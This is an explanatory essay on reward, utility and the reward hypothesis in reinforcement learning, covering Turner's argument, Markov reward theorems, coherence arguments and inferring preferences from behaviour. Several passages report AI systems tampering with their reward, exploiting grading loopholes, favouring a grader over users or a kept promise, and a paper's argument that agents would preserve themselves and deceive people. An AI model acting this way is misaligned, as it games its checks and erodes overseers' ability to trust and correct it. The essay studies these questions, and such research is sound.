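The box also gives an agent a reason to stay alive. Ring and Orseau consider a further version in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In a special case, the only alternative to that code is a simple program that always sets its own reward to 0. As long as the original agent survives, it can use the box to get the maximum reward at every step. The best policy for a reward-maximising agent is therefore also the best policy for an agent that values only its own survival.

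### Turner's argument

These agents pursue reward by definition, since the formula that chooses their actions contains it. A program that has learned from reward need not contain any such formula. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes what a program does without thereby becoming its goal. He had in mind model-free *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly. In a basic version, the policy has a parameter *θ*, and after each action the training changes it by

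*α* × G × (the gradient of log *π*(*a*) with respect to *θ*)

where *α* sets the size of the step and G is the return that followed. The gradient gives the direction in which *θ* has to move to make the action more likely.

Suppose the robot takes the bridge with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*θ*)), and *θ* starts at 0, so either route is equally likely. With *α* = 1, a safe crossing raises *θ* to 0.5 and the probability of taking the bridge to 0.62. A slip has a return of 0 and leaves *θ* unchanged. A trip by road lowers *θ* to −0.35 and the probability to 0.41. If the bridge is safe half the time, an attempt to cross raises *θ* by 0.25 on average, less than the 0.35 by which a road trip lowers it, so the robot tends to drift towards the road. The rewards affect *θ* only as multipliers in the updates. Once training stops, the robot keeps taking the road without receiving or representing any reward.

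In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens whatever in the robot led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later, the robot learns that the button strengthens its behaviour. Turner sees no reason for the robot to then want to press the button, because thoughts about the button didn't lead to its earlier successes. It might even prefer to leave the button alone, since pressing it could turn the robot into one that cared about the button and left the rubbish on the floor.

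Turner agrees that training selects policies that get a lot of reward, but argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If robots get a reward only for reaching a red object, training favours one that wants to reach red objects as much as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make this their main aim.

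By contrast, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that a trained agent continues to maximise the rewards it learned to anticipate, even if none arrive after training. Training aims to maximise the sum of future rewards, and an agent would get the most by taking control of its own reward mechanism, if it could do so safely. The paper concludes that the mere possibility of doing this later would give the agent a strong reason to preserve itself and deceive people in the meantime.

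This conclusion concerns the optimal policy, and training may not produce a policy close to it. Turner points out that the proofs that a learner will reach the optimal policy assume it tries everything, which no real learner does. A person doesn't become addicted to a drug merely because taking it would be rewarding. The disagreement is partly about how a capable program generalises from the rewards it has received to opportunities for reward it never encountered in training.

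Turner's argument is less convincing for some other kinds of program. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an internet forum, reports a reply in which the writer gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A program that predicts the reward of each plan and carries out the best one aims at reward, or at least at its own prediction of it. Turner's original claim was about model-free methods, and he accepted that AIXI would pursue reward.

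Turner has since acknowledged that language models raise another difficulty. Unlike the robot with the button, which began its training without any idea of reward, a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore have thoughts about reward early on, and training could strengthen them. Turner now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model would pursue reward, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce one that primarily pursues it.

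### Testing whether trained models pursue reward

Models do find ways to get reward that their designers didn't intend. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments that trained language models in four kinds of environment with loopholes, one of which let them tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This also fits Turner's account, since exploiting a loophole brought reward and training strengthened whatever led to it. Turner also distinguishes between finding an unintended solution to a task and trying to increase the reward for its own sake. As evidence that the second is rare, he cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

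It is hard to tell these motives apart by watching a model at work. As Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out, a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. (The *grader* is the person or program that scores the model's work.)

Højmark and colleagues tried to separate the two by changing what a model believes. They made two copies of the model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards code written with list comprehensions, while the developer prefers for-loops. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy writes list comprehensions than the second.

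If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if both copies followed the developer instead, and zero if they ignored both parties. A single copy wouldn't be enough, because it might write more list comprehensions after reading so much about them, or because it assumed that users wanted whatever graders wanted.

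In effect, the researchers change the model's beliefs and infer something about its preferences from how its choices change. They applied the experiment to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. Late versions often followed the grader against the wishes of users or developers.

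The same happened with honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish its task without that tool. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether its documents had said that graders reward honesty or that they reward finishing the task. This mattered much less for the early version.

The researchers tested the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. The average gap was 86 points in a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its grading, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. They also trained three models to please the user, the grader or the developer, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

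These results are evidence against the idea that training leaves a model indifferent to reward. They don't establish that a model values reward for its own sake, because the study's definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that pleases the grader for some other purpose, such as to avoid being changed. Following a grader's preferences is also different from taking control of a reward signal. One example comes close to Turner's description of an agent that prefers reward to completing its task. A late version of the model was asked for a random odd number, but after stray text suggested that a grader would reward even ones, it reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

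The o3 versions came from a run without safety training, so released models may behave differently. Højmark and colleagues warn, however, that training against bad behaviour may be a poor remedy for reward-seeking. While a grader is watching, a model that behaves well only to get reward looks the same as one that prefers to behave well. Penalising the reward-seeking model's mistakes may change its beliefs about what graders reward without changing its preferences.

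## When a utility over whole trajectories can be written as a sum of rewards

To train an agent by reward, a designer has to express a goal as a numerical reward for each step. Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which states that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Bowling and colleagues combine this with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

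The hypothesis does not define a goal or specify what a reward may depend on. Suppose a goal is a preference relation over lotteries that satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so that a utility function describes it. We can then ask when that utility is a sum of rewards.

### Rewards with a complete memory

This is easy if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent simply receives the change in utility at each step. If *h* is the history and *t* is the next step, the reward is

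*r*(*t*; *h*) = U(*h*·*t*) − U(*h*)

where *h*·*t* is the history *h* followed by *t*. Suppose the utility is 0 at the start, 0.3 after one step, 0.2 after two and 1 after three. The rewards are then 0.3, −0.1 and 0.8, which add up to 1. The intermediate utilities always cancel out in this way, so the total equals the final utility.

Bowling and colleagues accept that the hypothesis holds trivially on this reading. But working out each reward requires remembering the whole history, which the agent and its designer may both be unable to do.

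The formula also needs a utility for every unfinished trajectory, but the delivery robot has utilities only for complete ones. In his 2018 post *Utility versus Reward function*, Stuart Armstrong instead uses the agent's expected utility if it followed a *reference policy* from that point on. The reference policy can be any policy. The first reward is this expected utility after the first step, and each later reward is the change since the previous step. The rewards therefore add up to the expected utility after the last step. The trajectory is then complete, so this total equals its utility, whichever reference policy was chosen.

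For example, suppose the robot reads its ice sensor, gets a warning and then chooses a route:

| Reference policy | Reward for the warning | Crosses safely | Slips | Takes the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the road | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Always cross | 0.31 | 0.69 | −0.31 | 0.39 |

The rewards differ between the two rows, but in both they add up to 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a slip and 0.7 for the road. Armstrong proves that if the agent knows how many steps it will take, maximising these rewards leads to the same policies as maximising utility.

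Unlike the usual reward function, these rewards depend on the agent's beliefs. The 0.31 comes from the robot's probability of ice after a warning, so a robot with different beliefs would need different rewards. Armstrong notes that his proof applies only to agents that calculate their probabilities perfectly.

### Tasks that never end

Going from rewards to a utility is still easy when the task has no last step, because the discounted sum of bounded rewards is always bounded. To go from a utility to rewards, we have to make later rewards larger to cancel the discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward at step 50 is multiplied by 0.9⁴⁹, so we have to make it about 175 times as large.

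Armstrong proves that this works if the utility "asymptotically ignores the future". This means that the largest difference the agent's remaining choices can make to its expected utility shrinks towards zero as the history gets longer.

Even then, the rewards may grow without limit. Suppose choosing action *a* at step *i* adds 0.95*ⁱ* to the utility, which can therefore never exceed 19. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for choosing *a* is 0.95 at step 1, about 13 at step 50 and about 200 at step 100. This happens whenever the weights in the utility shrink more slowly than the discount. (The post gives this condition the wrong way round, but its formulas imply the version here.)

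Armstrong gives an example that his method can't handle, a utility that is 1 if the agent only ever chooses *a* and 0 if it ever chooses *b*. If the reference policy is "always choose *b*", the expected utility is 0 after every history, so all the rewards are 0 and the agent has no reason to choose *a*.

However, the method works here if the reference policy is instead "always choose *a*". The agent then gets a reward of 1 for starting with *a* and a penalty the first time it switches to *b*. The penalty cancels the 1 after discounting, so at step 50 it is about 175. Armstrong's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

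Some utilities can't be written as a sum of rewards, even if each reward can depend on the whole history so far. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent chooses *a* infinitely often and 0 otherwise, and suppose some rewards always add up to it. The agent could choose *a* until the running total is above 0.9, then *b* until it is below 0.1, and keep alternating this way. It would choose *a* infinitely often, so its utility would be 1, but the running total would keep falling below 0.1 and never converge to 1.

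### Rewards without a memory

In practice, designers usually want a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current step. In the earlier example with two actions and two observations, a utility function assigns a value to each of about 1.1 trillion trajectories, while a Markov reward assigns a value to each of only four kinds of step. The four axioms allow any assignment of utilities to the trajectories, so a Markov reward requires a further condition.

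Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use a strict form of *memorylessness*, in which the past never changes how the agent ranks possible continuations. Let *t* be a step and *τ* a continuation. If the agent ranks continuations the same way with or without *t* in front, then U(*t*·*τ*) and U(*τ*) both describe that ranking. A utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so

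U(*t*·*τ*) = *r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*) × U(*τ*)

for some number *r*(*t*) and some positive number *m*(*t*). Each step has a reward and also a multiplier for everything that follows it. The multiplier works like a discount factor, except that it can differ from step to step.

An earlier paper had already found that one fixed discount factor isn't enough. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down to a lower one but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. We can see the problem by adding some utilities for jumping:

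| | Stay forever | Go down at once | Stay one step, then go down |
|---|---|---|---|
| High path | 50 | 80 | 70 |
| Middle path | 0 | 90 | 80 |

With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, a step along the high path must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying there forever is worth −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20. A step along the middle path must have a reward of 80 − 0.9 × 90 = −1, so staying there forever is worth −10. These rewards rank the middle path above the high one, but the agent prefers the high one. No other fixed discount factor fits both rows. A reward of 16.7 and a multiplier of 2/3 for each step along the high path, with a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 8/9 for each step along the middle path, reproduce all six numbers.

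A designer who only needs the best policy can still use a fixed discount factor. Pitis proves that, for any discount factor below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct utility to both the best policy and any single departure from it. The rewards of −2 and −1 come from this function. The agent on the cliff would correctly go down at once, but if it could not, it would prefer the wrong path. This error matters because real agents rarely find the best policy.

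### What Pitis compares

Pitis starts from preferences between pairs of a state and a policy, rather than between trajectories. Suppose a climber takes a dangerous route and gets down safely. We could judge this trajectory by what happened or by what might have happened, which depends on what the climber would have done in an accident. A policy includes this information because it specifies the agent's response to every possible event. However, preferences between these pairs are hard to observe, because an agent only ever chooses between policies that start from the same state.

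Pitis's result follows from seven axioms. The first four are versions of the usual axioms. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that differ only in situations that can't arise. The sixth requires the agent to rank plans for the future the same way just before and just after an action. The seventh ensures that what happens very late makes little difference.

These axioms allow a multiplier greater than 1 at some steps, as long as there is discounting in the long run. Earlier work by Meyer and Epstein ruled this out because they assumed that utilities have a limit, and putting enough copies of such a step in front of a trajectory could make its utility as large as we like. Pitis replies that a trajectory with endless copies of one step may be impossible. For example, a chess program doesn't need to evaluate a game in which it moves the same pawn to the same square forever.

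### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that see only observations, which may not reveal the environment's state. Their theorem covers finite trajectories of any length.

They call their extra axiom *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utility, it means that putting a step *t* in front of two lotteries multiplies the difference between them by *γ*(*t*), a number from 0 to 1:

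U(*t*·A) − U(*t*·B) = *γ*(*t*) × (U(A) − U(B))

An axiom about preferences can't mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues express the same idea as indifference between two lotteries. Let *q* = 1/(1 + *γ*(*t*)). Then for all lotteries A and B, the agent is indifferent between

*q*(*t*·A) + (1 − *q*)B  and  *q*(*t*·B) + (1 − *q*)A

If *γ*(*t*) is 1, then *q* is one half. Suppose *t* is an hour's wait, A is a feast and B is a snack. The agent has an even chance of getting either meal, but one of the two would come only after the wait. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent to which meal is delayed.

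The *Markov reward theorem* is that preferences satisfy the four usual axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if some utility function that represents them has the form

U(*t*·*τ*) = *r*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) × U(*τ*)

with a utility of 0 for the empty trajectory, which has no steps. The proof is short. Let A be the continuation *τ* and let B be the empty trajectory. Then *t*·B is just the step *t*, and if we call its utility *r*(*t*), the equation for differences becomes the formula above. In the other direction, subtracting the formula for one continuation from the formula for another gives back the equation for differences.

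For example, suppose there are two kinds of step, *x* and *y*, with U(*x*) = 1, U(*y*) = 2 and U(*x*·*y*) = 2.8. The rewards are *r*(*x*) = 1 and *r*(*y*) = 2. Since 2.8 = 1 + *γ*(*x*) × 2, the discount *γ*(*x*) is 0.9. The utility of doing *x* twice must then be 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If the agent assigns *x*·*x* any other utility, no Markov reward can represent its preferences.

Once we know the axioms hold, we can find the rewards and discounts from a few short trajectories. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that uses only trajectories made of a single step or the same step repeated. It sorts these trajectories by preference and, for each one, finds the probability at which the agent is indifferent between that trajectory and a lottery over the best and the worst.

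We can change rewards in fewer ways than utilities without changing the agent's preferences. We can multiply every reward by 10, but we can't add 1 to every reward. If the discounts are all 1, this would add 1 to the utility of a one-step trajectory and 20 to that of a twenty-step one, so the agent might start to prefer longer trajectories.

### From discounted rewards to a plain sum

Several standard objectives are special cases of the formula. If *γ* is the same number below 1 for every step, the formula gives the usual discounted return. If *γ* is 1 for every step, it gives a plain sum of rewards. A step with a *γ* of 0 ends an episode, because later rewards don't count.

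For tasks that never end, Bowling and colleagues rank one policy at least as high as another if, from some step onwards, its expected total reward is at least as high. A policy with a higher average reward per step therefore always ranks higher. But this rule leaves some pairs of policies unranked. Suppose one policy alternates between earning 1 and −1, so its total alternates between 1 and 0, and another earns 0.5 once and then nothing. Each has the higher total half the time, so neither ranks above the other.

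Sutton's hypothesis refers to a sum of rewards, which strictly speaking requires every *γ* to be 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that this corresponds to an axiom they call *additivity*, which is stronger than memorylessness. It implies that if one first half of a trajectory is at least as good as another, and one second half is at least as good as another, then the two better halves together are at least as good as the two worse ones. Memorylessness doesn't guarantee this, because a good first half might have a small multiplier that makes the second half nearly worthless.

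An even stronger axiom, *path-obliviousness*, applies when only the first and last states of a trajectory matter. The trajectory's utility is then the value of its last state minus the value of its first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say this axiom suits chess and freestyle swimming but not gymnastics or figure skating, where judges score the whole performance. The axiom wouldn't suit the delivery robot either, unless the state included the time.

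### Coffee exactly once

Many ordinary goals don't meet the conditions for a Markov reward. Suppose you want a robot to bring you coffee exactly once, so a trajectory has a utility of 1 if it contains one coffee and 0 otherwise. For a single step, "coffee" is better than "none", but after a first coffee the ranking reverses, which memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference both forbid.

We can also show the failure by calculating the discount. The reward for coffee has to be 1, because one coffee alone has a utility of 1. Two coffees in a row then have a utility of 1 + *γ*(coffee) × 1. This should equal 0, so *γ*(coffee) would have to be −1, but negative discounts aren't allowed.

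The problem disappears if the reward can also depend on one remembered bit, which records whether the robot has already brought coffee:

| Already had coffee? | Step | Reward | Discount for what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | none | 0 | 1 |
| No | coffee | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | none | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | coffee | −1 | 0 |

The first coffee earns a reward of 1, and the second cancels it. After that, the discount of 0 means further coffees make no difference. The robot also needs access to the bit, or it couldn't tell when to stop, and an empty cup on your desk would be enough to give it that access.

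We can repair other memory-dependent preferences in the same way, by adding the relevant part of the past to the state. Pitis does this by grouping histories that end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of future policies. The coffee robot has three groups: no coffee so far, one coffee, and more than one. The table needs only one bit because the discount of 0 replaces the third group. However, the number of groups can be infinite even if the environment has only a few states, and keeping track of the group is then no easier than keeping track of the full history.

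In a 2026 paper on habits and changing attitudes to risk, Haskell looks for the smallest memory that lets an agent evaluate plans one step at a time. Two histories belong in the same group if they end in the same physical state, if the agent is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and if both conditions still hold after any further steps the histories share. Haskell proves that no coarser grouping would be enough. Under further conditions, the memory splits into one part for beliefs and one for tastes. A robot might remember ice warnings because they affect its predictions, and coffees because they affect what it wants next.

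### Different gifts for two customers

The best-known objections to the hypothesis are in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). Abel and colleagues consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. A Markov reward can express many tasks of each type, but they prove that it can't express all of them. They also give efficient algorithms for constructing rewards.

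One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and it accepts only policies that take different actions in the two states. Suppose a robot visits two customers by turns and brings each one cake or flowers. You don't mind who gets which, as long as the gifts differ. With a Markov reward, each policy's value is a number for the first customer's gift plus a number for the second's:

| | Second gets cake | Second gets flowers |
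|---|---|---|
| First gets cake | *c*₁ + *c*₂ | *c*₁ + *f*₂ |
| First gets flowers | *f*₁ + *c*₂ | *f*₁ + *f*₂ |

The two acceptable policies have values *c*₁ + *f*₂ and *f*₁ + *c*₂. The sum of these values equals the sum of the values of the two unacceptable policies, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher values than both unacceptable ones.

Bowling and colleagues point out that this task violates temporal γ-indifference. The best gift for the second customer depends on what the first one got, just as the value of a coffee depends on earlier coffees. The problem goes away if the agent remembers the first gift.

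The other counterexample is less convincing. In it, the only acceptable policy takes the second action in the left-hand state and the first action in the right-hand state. An agent that follows this policy never reaches the right-hand state, so a policy that takes the second action in both states produces the same trajectories, and no reward can give it a lower value. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same lotteries. This assumption is hard to avoid in the trajectory model, because a policy matters only through the trajectories it makes likely. Someone might still care what an agent would do in a situation it never meets, for instance because this reveals something about its character, but that preference concerns the agent rather than what happens.

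### Penalties for variance

Bowling and colleagues also discuss an agent that wants a high return but dislikes variance. The agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, with equal chances, and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose its objective is the mean of the total minus three times the variance:

| Second choice | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
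| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Opposite of the first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best policy chooses the opposite of what the agent received before, so it has to remember the first number. If the reward were Markov, there would always be a best policy that ignores it. Bowling and colleagues therefore treat this as another failure of temporal γ-indifference and suggest adding the first number to the state.

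This produces the right policy, since a designer can now reward the agent for choosing the opposite number. But it doesn't reproduce the agent's preferences, because a penalty for variance also violates independence. The agent prefers 1 for certain (score 1) to 0 for certain (score 0). If we mix each of these with an equal chance of 0, the first becomes an even chance of 0 or 1, which scores −0.25, while the second is still 0 for certain, so the ranking reverses. No utility function over totals can represent such preferences, however much the agent remembers. Objectives with a limit on some other quantity, such as the chance of losing a parcel, have the same problem.

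### Valuing the ability to choose

Another common objective violates independence, and a recent paper defends it. Many algorithms train agents to choose at random, with better actions more likely. In the usual rule, the probability of an action with value Q is proportional to e^(*β*Q), where a higher *β* makes the agent choose the best action more often. If crossing the bridge is worth 0.8, taking the road is worth 0.7 and *β* is 10, the robot crosses the bridge about 73 per cent of the time.

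These algorithms also add a bonus to the value of a choice, equal to the *entropy* of the agent's policy (a measure of how random it is) divided by *β*. For the robot, the average value is about 0.773 and the bonus about 0.058, so having the choice is worth about 0.831. This is more than either route is worth, but independence implies that a lottery between the routes can't be worth more than the better one.

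Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, responds by separating chance from choice. If the weather decides the robot's route, independence applies and the situation is worth the average. If the robot decides, it could still change its mind, and this is worth something extra. Pitis then places four conditions on choices:

- The ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values.
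- An action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were unavailable.
- Better actions are more likely.
- Improving an action never makes the choice worth less.

With at least three actions, these conditions lead to the usual rule and the entropy bonus, for some value of *β*. Pitis admits that the second condition is a strong assumption and that much of the result depends on it. The first can also give strange results when actions are similar. If somebody paints a line down the middle of the bridge and the robot treats the two lanes as separate actions, its chance of crossing rises from 73 to about 84 per cent.

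No utility function over trajectories can include this bonus. A robot that chooses at random and a robot whose route depends on the weather may face the same lottery over trajectories, but only the first gets the bonus. Pitis considers it the designer's decision whether an agent should value its own ability to choose.

### Is the reward hypothesis true?

The reward hypothesis is true under certain conditions, which depend on what kind of reward we allow:

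| Kind of reward | Conditions on preferences over finite trajectories |
|---|---|
| Depends on the whole history | the four axioms |
| Markov, with a discount for each step | the four axioms and temporal γ-indifference |
| Markov, with a plain sum | the four axioms and additivity |

Bowling and colleagues say that their work identifies what the hypothesis requires, without confirming or refuting it. The Markov version is false as a claim about every goal a person might have, because wanting coffee exactly once is a sensible goal. It is more defensible as advice to designers, who can often expand the state to include the information the reward needs. Expanding the state doesn't help with preferences that violate the four axioms.

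Psychologists have shown in many experiments that people often violate those axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are different from their behaviour in pursuing them, so irrational behaviour doesn't prove that the goals are irrational. This reply is fair if people are making mistakes, but weaker for people who understand the axioms and still stand by their Allais choices.

The answer also changes if a goal is a way of behaving instead of a preference relation. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the hypothesis is trivially true if the goal is to follow a particular policy that picks one action in each state. The designer can give a reward of 1 for the policy's action and −1 for any other. But writing this reward function requires already knowing what the agent should do in every state, which is usually what the agent was supposed to find out.

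Abel and Ho, who treat reward as a notation for preferences, add that the numbers have no meaning until we decide how to combine them. We could take the sum, the discounted sum or the average of the rewards 2, −1, 0 and 4, and each choice can express different preferences. They also note that researchers have mostly valued Markov rewards for making computation easier, not for the range of goals they can express.

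Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Miura that Markov rewards with several numbers at each step can express strictly more than those with one. However, they point out that using this extra expressiveness violates at least one of their axioms.

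## Attributing beliefs and preferences to people and AI systems from their behaviour

Suppose we see the delivery robot take the road. It may assign probability 0.6 to the bridge being safe and value the road at 0.7. Or it may assign probability 0.8 and value the road at 0.9. The robot would choose the road in both cases, so we can't tell from this trip alone whether it is pessimistic about ice or cautious about losing parcels.

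Another choice might. Suppose we offer the robot a spin of a wheel with an 80 per cent chance of the one-hour delivery and a 20 per cent chance of a lost parcel. A robot that values the road at 0.7 takes the spin, and one that values it at 0.9 still takes the road. (Descriptions with state-dependent utilities would survive this test, since they fit every choice.)

The robot may also have made a mistake. Perhaps it assigns probability 0.8 to the bridge, values the road at 0.7, and has a fault that sends it down the worse route. The same fault could affect its answer about the wheel, so offering it more choices of this kind doesn't tell us whether it chose by mistake. To infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, we have to assume something about how well it acts on them.

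### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, among others, has raised a more basic objection, which is that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function over trajectories. To construct one for a policy *π*, let

U(*τ*) = 1 if every action in *τ* is one that *π* might take after the history before it, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows *π* gets a utility of 1 for certain, whatever it believes about the world, and no policy can do better. For a robot that always takes the road, this function gives 1 to the road and 0 to the bridge, even on a day without ice. AI Impacts' essay *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which maximises a utility function that returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does.

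The construction also works for the robot that paid a cent for each of three trades between streets and ended up where it began. If the utility is 1 for trajectories that contain those three trades and 0 for all others, the robot maximises its utility by making the trades, even though it loses three cents. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show that an agent has circular preferences, as long as its preferences may be about whole trajectories.

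This doesn't contradict the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which never limits which trajectories an agent may like.

The objection matters because some writers have argued from the axioms to conclusions about advanced AI. They claim that a capable system will avoid preferences that others can exploit, and will therefore maximise expected utility. They infer that it will pursue goals in the world and perhaps resist people who get in its way. *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a LessWrong post, summarises Shah's reply that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising some utility function doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. The post accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments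 imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concedes that arguments for coherent preferences don't rule out any behaviour.

### Limiting what preferences may depend on

One response is to forbid utility functions that depend on every detail of the history. For example, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memorylessness axiom requires that an agent's ranking of possible futures not depend on the past.

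But memorylessness isn't enough to exclude the twitching creature. If its twitches depend only on its current state, they are optimal under a Markov reward for whichever twitch it makes in each state. We also have to stop the reward from depending on the action. Suppose a robot's utility may depend only on which street it ends up with and how much money it has left. The robot with the circular trades finishes with its original street and three cents less. It could still be maximising utility if it were indifferent to money or liked losing it. The trades are a mistake only if we also assume that it prefers more money to less.

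Each added assumption lets us predict more about behaviour from the claim "this agent maximises expected utility", but none of them follows from the axioms. Defenders of the argument about AI can point to training, because developers usually grade a system by results, and a strategy that keeps returning to its starting point scores poorly. This argument is reasonable but empirical, since it depends on how people build AI systems, and it faces Turner's point that a system need not want whatever its training rewarded.

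The restriction also excludes some sensible preferences. Someone who wants to keep a promise or have coffee exactly once cares about the history as well as the result.

### Agents and devices

We could instead allow any utility function but give less weight to complicated ones. The function that rewards a system for following exactly the policy it already follows contains a complete description of that policy, so it is no shorter than a list of what the system does. A useful description of the system in terms of goals should be shorter than that list.

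Orseau and colleagues turn this idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a *device*, a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an *agent*, which has a goal and a model of its environment. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made a similar distinction, and they borrow three of his examples. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it falls along a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is better described as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is shorter than the long list of apparently arbitrary numbers that make up the network.

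The method gives each hypothesis a starting weight and updates it by Bayes' rule. If both kinds of description start at one half, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of its actions averaged over possible goals, and M_d is their probability averaged over possible devices. In the most general version, the starting weights halve with each extra bit of description, as AIXI's do. Suppose the shortest goal that fits the behaviour exactly takes 20 bits and the shortest device takes 30. If these dominate the averages, the odds are about a thousand to one in favour of an agent.

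Orseau and colleagues tested a simpler version in a grid world, where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and makes occasional mistakes. A device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. These inputs have 24 combinations, and the device can respond to each with one of four moves. That gives 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, devices that always respond to the same combination with the same move.

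We can work out a small example from their formulas. Suppose the triangle moves right ten times through empty cells, and each time this is the only best move towards the red balloon and not a good move towards any other. The formula for agents averages over every possible rate of mistakes and gives these moves a probability of 1/11 if red is the goal. Red is one of four goals, so M_g is about 1/44. A device in the same situation all ten times could make any of four moves, and the formula for devices gives M_d = 1/286. The probability that the triangle is an agent is then about 0.87. If the triangle kept following the walls instead, a simple device would predict its moves much better than the goal of reaching any balloon would.

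People often change their minds partway through a task, so the method also lets an agent switch goals, with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. A system can switch goals occasionally and still look like an agent, but not if it switches constantly.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's prior, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative. Under the most general prior, the odds in favour of an agent also have a limit, however long we watch. A device can contain a planning program and a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device, and the limit is set by the fixed amount this adds to the description's length. A prior that penalises slow programs as well as long ones avoids the limit, because planning takes time.

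### Simplicity and mistaken people

Simplicity helps to separate Go programs from stones, but it isn't enough to determine what an imperfect agent wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

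Without further assumptions, this is impossible. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns one into the other, because a planner may ignore the reward and produce the same policy every time. Armstrong and Mindermann give three extreme ways to explain any policy. For the robot on the road, they are:

| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every reward is 0 | It takes the road whatever the rewards are |
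| To do exactly what it does | It picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing what it does | It picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Other difficulties in learning rewards are milder. Adding a constant to a reward function often makes no difference to the best policy, so we don't need to know which constant is right. If several reward functions explain an optimal agent's behaviour in one environment, we can watch it in others to narrow them down. But more environments don't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the person's entire policy.

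An assistant that doesn't know the reward function could do a lot of damage. Suppose it must choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of −1. The wrong choice loses 2 compared with the right one, and tossing a coin loses 1 on average. Everitt and colleagues (2017) generalised this by proving that, whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could.

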